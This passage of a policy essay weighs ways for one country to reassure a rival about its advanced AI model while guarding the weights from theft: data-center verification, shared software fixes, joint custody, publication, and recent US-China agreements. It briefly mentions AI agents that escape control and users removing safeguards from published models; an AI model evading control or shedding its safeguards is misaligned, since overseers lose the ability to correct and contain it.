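Inspectors can't measure a model's purpose, but they may be able to find out what a data center is doing. This would reassure B mainly by making A's other promises believable. In the most detailed study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six possible sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips, which could keep a record of what the chips do
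- devices that tap the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying.

Baker and colleagues think governments would need little preparation to start using the methods that rely on people, although it is unclear how well these methods would work against a loyal workforce. A cheating government could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make much more progress. The study, a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

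Much of the checking would be what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. A data center records what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and then they check whether the unconfirmed chip time is enough for a violation. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can account for 20.6 million, the owner could have used only one million for something else, so a forbidden training run that needed five million can't have happened there.

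But one million chip-hours would keep 1,000 chips busy for about six weeks, which could be plenty for breaking into another country's networks with a finished model. So this kind of verification is much better at detecting the training of a new model than the misuse of an old one. B could confirm that A wasn't pulling further ahead but would still fear the model A already had.

The owner might also have a data center that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Nobody has established how small a facility would have to be to escape notice, and researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment. The paper also leaves open the most important question here, which is how the United States and China would check each other's domestic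 enforcement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could begin physically inspecting data centers now, though inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, which would happen at short notice and involve taking apart sample chips and constantly monitoring for deception, aren't yet feasible.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. The study proposes using such methods to enforce American export controls first, which would also test them for later international agreements. This order makes sense as engineering, but Chinese officials who first meet the technology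 as a way to deny them chips will have trouble seeing it as a source of reassurance.

### Can inspectors look without stealing?

An inspection regime can make theft easier. Foreign inspectors would enter buildings that SL5 rules are meant to seal, and a foreign intelligence service would want its own people among them. A device that taps traffic between chips might also expose the weights. Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality, including protection against theft, as a requirement for any workable system.

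The data center could reduce the danger by giving inspectors only a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A common kind is 32 bytes long, however large the file. Nobody can rebuild the weights from it, but if the owner later shows the inspectors a different file, the codes won't match. The inspectors could then choose a few recorded jobs and rerun them on a small group of computers that both countries guard, to check that the jobs were what the owner claimed.

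*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, even if neither country trusts the other's processors. Somebody would still have to analyze the records, and the method doesn't address hidden data centers. The system would take time to build and test, and experts from both countries would have to try to defeat it before either country relied on it.

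Strong theft protection could make verification easier. An SL5 enclave has few outside connections and runs only signed code, so inspectors would have fewer cables to watch and fewer programs to identify than in an ordinary laboratory. The cap on outgoing data would also apply to the inspectors' equipment. But the vetting and sealed networks would keep out spies, one of the six sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe. A country that wanted to be both secure and believable would therefore have to give inspectors some of the information that spies used to collect.

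A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. It would let any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and it would protect whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum. Its inspection agency would have to take every precaution to safeguard commercial secrets. A company that had spent years building an SL5 data center would want to know what those precautions were, because a legal duty of confidentiality wouldn't stop a spy among the inspectors.

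### Sharing what the model finds

A could also keep its weights secure and give B some of the protection the model provides. The simplest way would be to use the model to find flaws in widely used software and make sure B gets the fixes promptly. The premise of exclusive possession would still hold, but A's offense would be less likely to exceed B's defense.

In the earlier formula, the model adds *x* to A's offense and *y* to its defense. If A passes on a share *s* of the defensive benefit, B's margin of safety becomes:

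50 + *s* × *y* − *x*

With *x* and *y* both at 60, B is short by 10 without help and becomes safe once *s* exceeds one-sixth. A's margin stays at 110 because the fixes don't add to B's offense, whereas a theft would cut it to 50. The fixes would also remove some of A's opportunities to attack, which would help B further but be a real loss for A's intelligence services.

Project Glasswing already gives selected organizations help from a guarded model, and anyone who uses the repaired software gets some of the benefit. OpenAI has called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing "emerging vulnerabilities and threats", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Zelikow and colleagues want the United States and its partners to evaluate AI threats and develop countermeasures together, but their plan is meant to secure "democratic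 advantage". It would reassure Japan or Britain much more than China, because A has to share with a rival to reassure it.

Fixes can also help attackers, who may be able to find a flaw by comparing a program before and after the fix, then use it against people who haven't installed the fix. If B's government received the details before everyone else, it could attack other countries during the delay. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western security researchers suspect that China's intelligence services use some of these reports. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. A would do better to send its findings to the software's makers and give every country the fix at the same time.

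B would still wonder what A was holding back. It could roughly check this by searching a program A had already searched. Suppose B's researchers find 50 flaws on their own. If 45 were already on A's list, A is probably sharing most of what it finds. If only 10 were, either A's model is less capable than B feared or A is keeping many flaws for itself. The check would fail if A withheld only the few flaws that B's researchers were unlikely to find, which would probably be the most useful for an attack.

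Shared fixes also wouldn't help with software that only B uses. B's army would be very unlikely to send the code for its command system to an American company for inspection. But A can't take back a repair once B has installed it, whereas a government can break a promise about how it will use a model at any time. This makes shared fixes unusually good evidence, even from a government that B distrusts.

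### Putting the weights under joint control

A could share control of the model instead of sharing its products. An international laboratory could hold the weights, guard them as strictly as any national laboratory would, and answer questions from each member country under agreed rules. A would no longer have exclusive possession. If the model helped with both attack and defense, and both countries could use it equally, each would have a margin of 50 in the earlier example without anyone stealing the weights.

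The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The American report on which Baruch based his plan also recommended spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs.

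The two governments disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open itself to inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control began. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation, and the Soviet Union wouldn't give up its veto. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it was never adopted.

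The same dispute could easily arise over AI. B would want A to hand over its best model before B admitted inspectors, and A would want inspections first. Some of the technical problems would be worse than in 1946. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with the records, but nobody could prove that A hadn't kept a copy of its weights. Spreading the model among several countries would also give less warning, because a government that seized a plant for making bomb material would still have to build bombs, while one that seized a working data center might use the model the same day.

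It might help if the laboratory encrypted the weights and divided the key between A and B, so that neither could decrypt them alone. But chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled those chips might be able to copy the weights. Both countries would therefore need chips they could trust, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. An international staff would also give every member's intelligence service a chance to place someone inside.

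This remedy would require one of the largest sacrifices from the owner, which would have to give up its lead and perhaps take a company's most valuable property. If it worked, it could also be one of the most reassuring to the rival. Neither the technology nor the politics is anywhere near ready.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights ends A's exclusive possession without any negotiation. B can download the model, so A has nothing left to guard. But terrorists and criminals can download it too, and A can't recall the copies.

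In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that the short-term effects of developers sharing their work more freely would be mostly good, and that openness might make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. But openness about source code and scientific methods could leave the leading developers closer together when the most advanced AI arrived, so that one that paused for safety would be more likely to be overtaken. He saw a much better case for openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals, both of which a developer could share without giving away its model.

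Bostrom's concern applies to published weights, although he was writing before large language models were valuable enough to steal. If every laboratory could start from A's model, A would have less time to test its next one. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, which Hickey thinks makes it harder to separate civilian uses from military ones.

Publication wouldn't make the two countries equal either, because A would have far more chips to run the model on. This may not matter for B's safety, since in the earlier example B needed only slightly more than a sixth of the model's defensive benefit to withstand A. But if the model helped only with attack, publication would leave both countries exposed and would also arm third countries and criminals.

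Chinese companies already publish many of their best models, but this has done little to reassure American officials. In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues thought the world's best open-weight model might be Chinese, naming one from Tencent, and newer Chinese releases such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have come close to closed American models on some tasks. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may have had closed models in mind too. Still, there is little reason to expect Chinese officials to find open American models more reassuring, especially if American companies kept stronger models for themselves.

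Publishing the weights would be less dangerous after a delay. For six months or a year before release, A could use the model to repair common software, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find with it. The delay wouldn't help if the model could design a pathogen, since a software update can't protect people from a new disease.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the same two agreements, although the American text uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

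The announcement of the US-China incident channel didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It also wasn't clear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If criminals stole a laboratory's weights, for example, the announcement wouldn't oblige the laboratory's government to report the theft.

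Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Protecting weights from criminals would fit under the second topic. In a speech on November 10, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could be a small first step toward Hickey's mutual testing, which would go much further by having each government let the other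 test its models.

The governments went a little further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders wanted people to have a part in every military decision an AI system makes, and did not want AI to act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

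This is a red line of the kind Hickey proposed, but a weak one. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The agreement would apparently allow a system that drew up long lists of targets for an officer to approve, or a hacking campaign that a person ordered and an AI model carried out.

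None of this covers model weights. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the two governments' September statements side by side, and neither passage mentions weights or verification. The November understanding limits how armies use AI, regardless of who holds the model or how well they guard it. During the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

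The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said they must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much as a way to compete that strong joint action is very difficult. The incident channel may still be useful because it could keep one country from mistaking an accident or a criminal attack for an act of war.

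### Which remedies reassure without inviting theft?

The remedies at the top of this ranking give a rival useful reassurance while keeping the weights safe. The ranking is a judgment about current models, whose clearest military use is hacking.

| Rank | Remedy | Reassurance for a rival | Added risk of losing the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharing fixes for common software | Moderate | Almost none | The owner may hold back the most useful flaws |
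| 2 | Limits on particular weapons, with inspections | Moderate, but not for hacking | Small | The owner can change a weapon's software |
| 3 | Checks on chips and data centers | Small now, perhaps large later | Moderate | Unfinished technology and hidden data centers |
| 4 | International custody | Large if it worked | Large | The owner could keep a secret copy |
| 5 | Stopping at SL3 | Some | Large, by design | Criminals may get in as well |
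| 6 | Publishing the weights | Some | Certain | Nobody can take the model back |

Sharing fixes comes first partly because A can start without a treaty or B's cooperation. West Germany could likewise have built its web of infantry unilaterally. Limits on weapons come next because inspectors would examine missiles and drones and wouldn't need access to the weights.

The ranking of the middle two is a closer call. International custody would do more for B than chip inspections would, but it would give many more people access to the weights, and an owner that cheated could still have the model after everyone else had relaxed. Chip inspections can start simple and become more intrusive as the technology improves. They would also have to work before any government could sensibly accept international custody.

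Stopping at SL3 is better than publication only because A could add more protection later. Both remedies reassure B by giving up on the purpose of guarding the weights, and both could allow a dangerous model to reach people whom neither government can deter.

The ranking would change if models became much better at inventing weapons than at finding software flaws. Shared fixes would then help B little, and B would have more reason to insist on inspecting A's data centers, though A would also have more reason to keep inspectors out.
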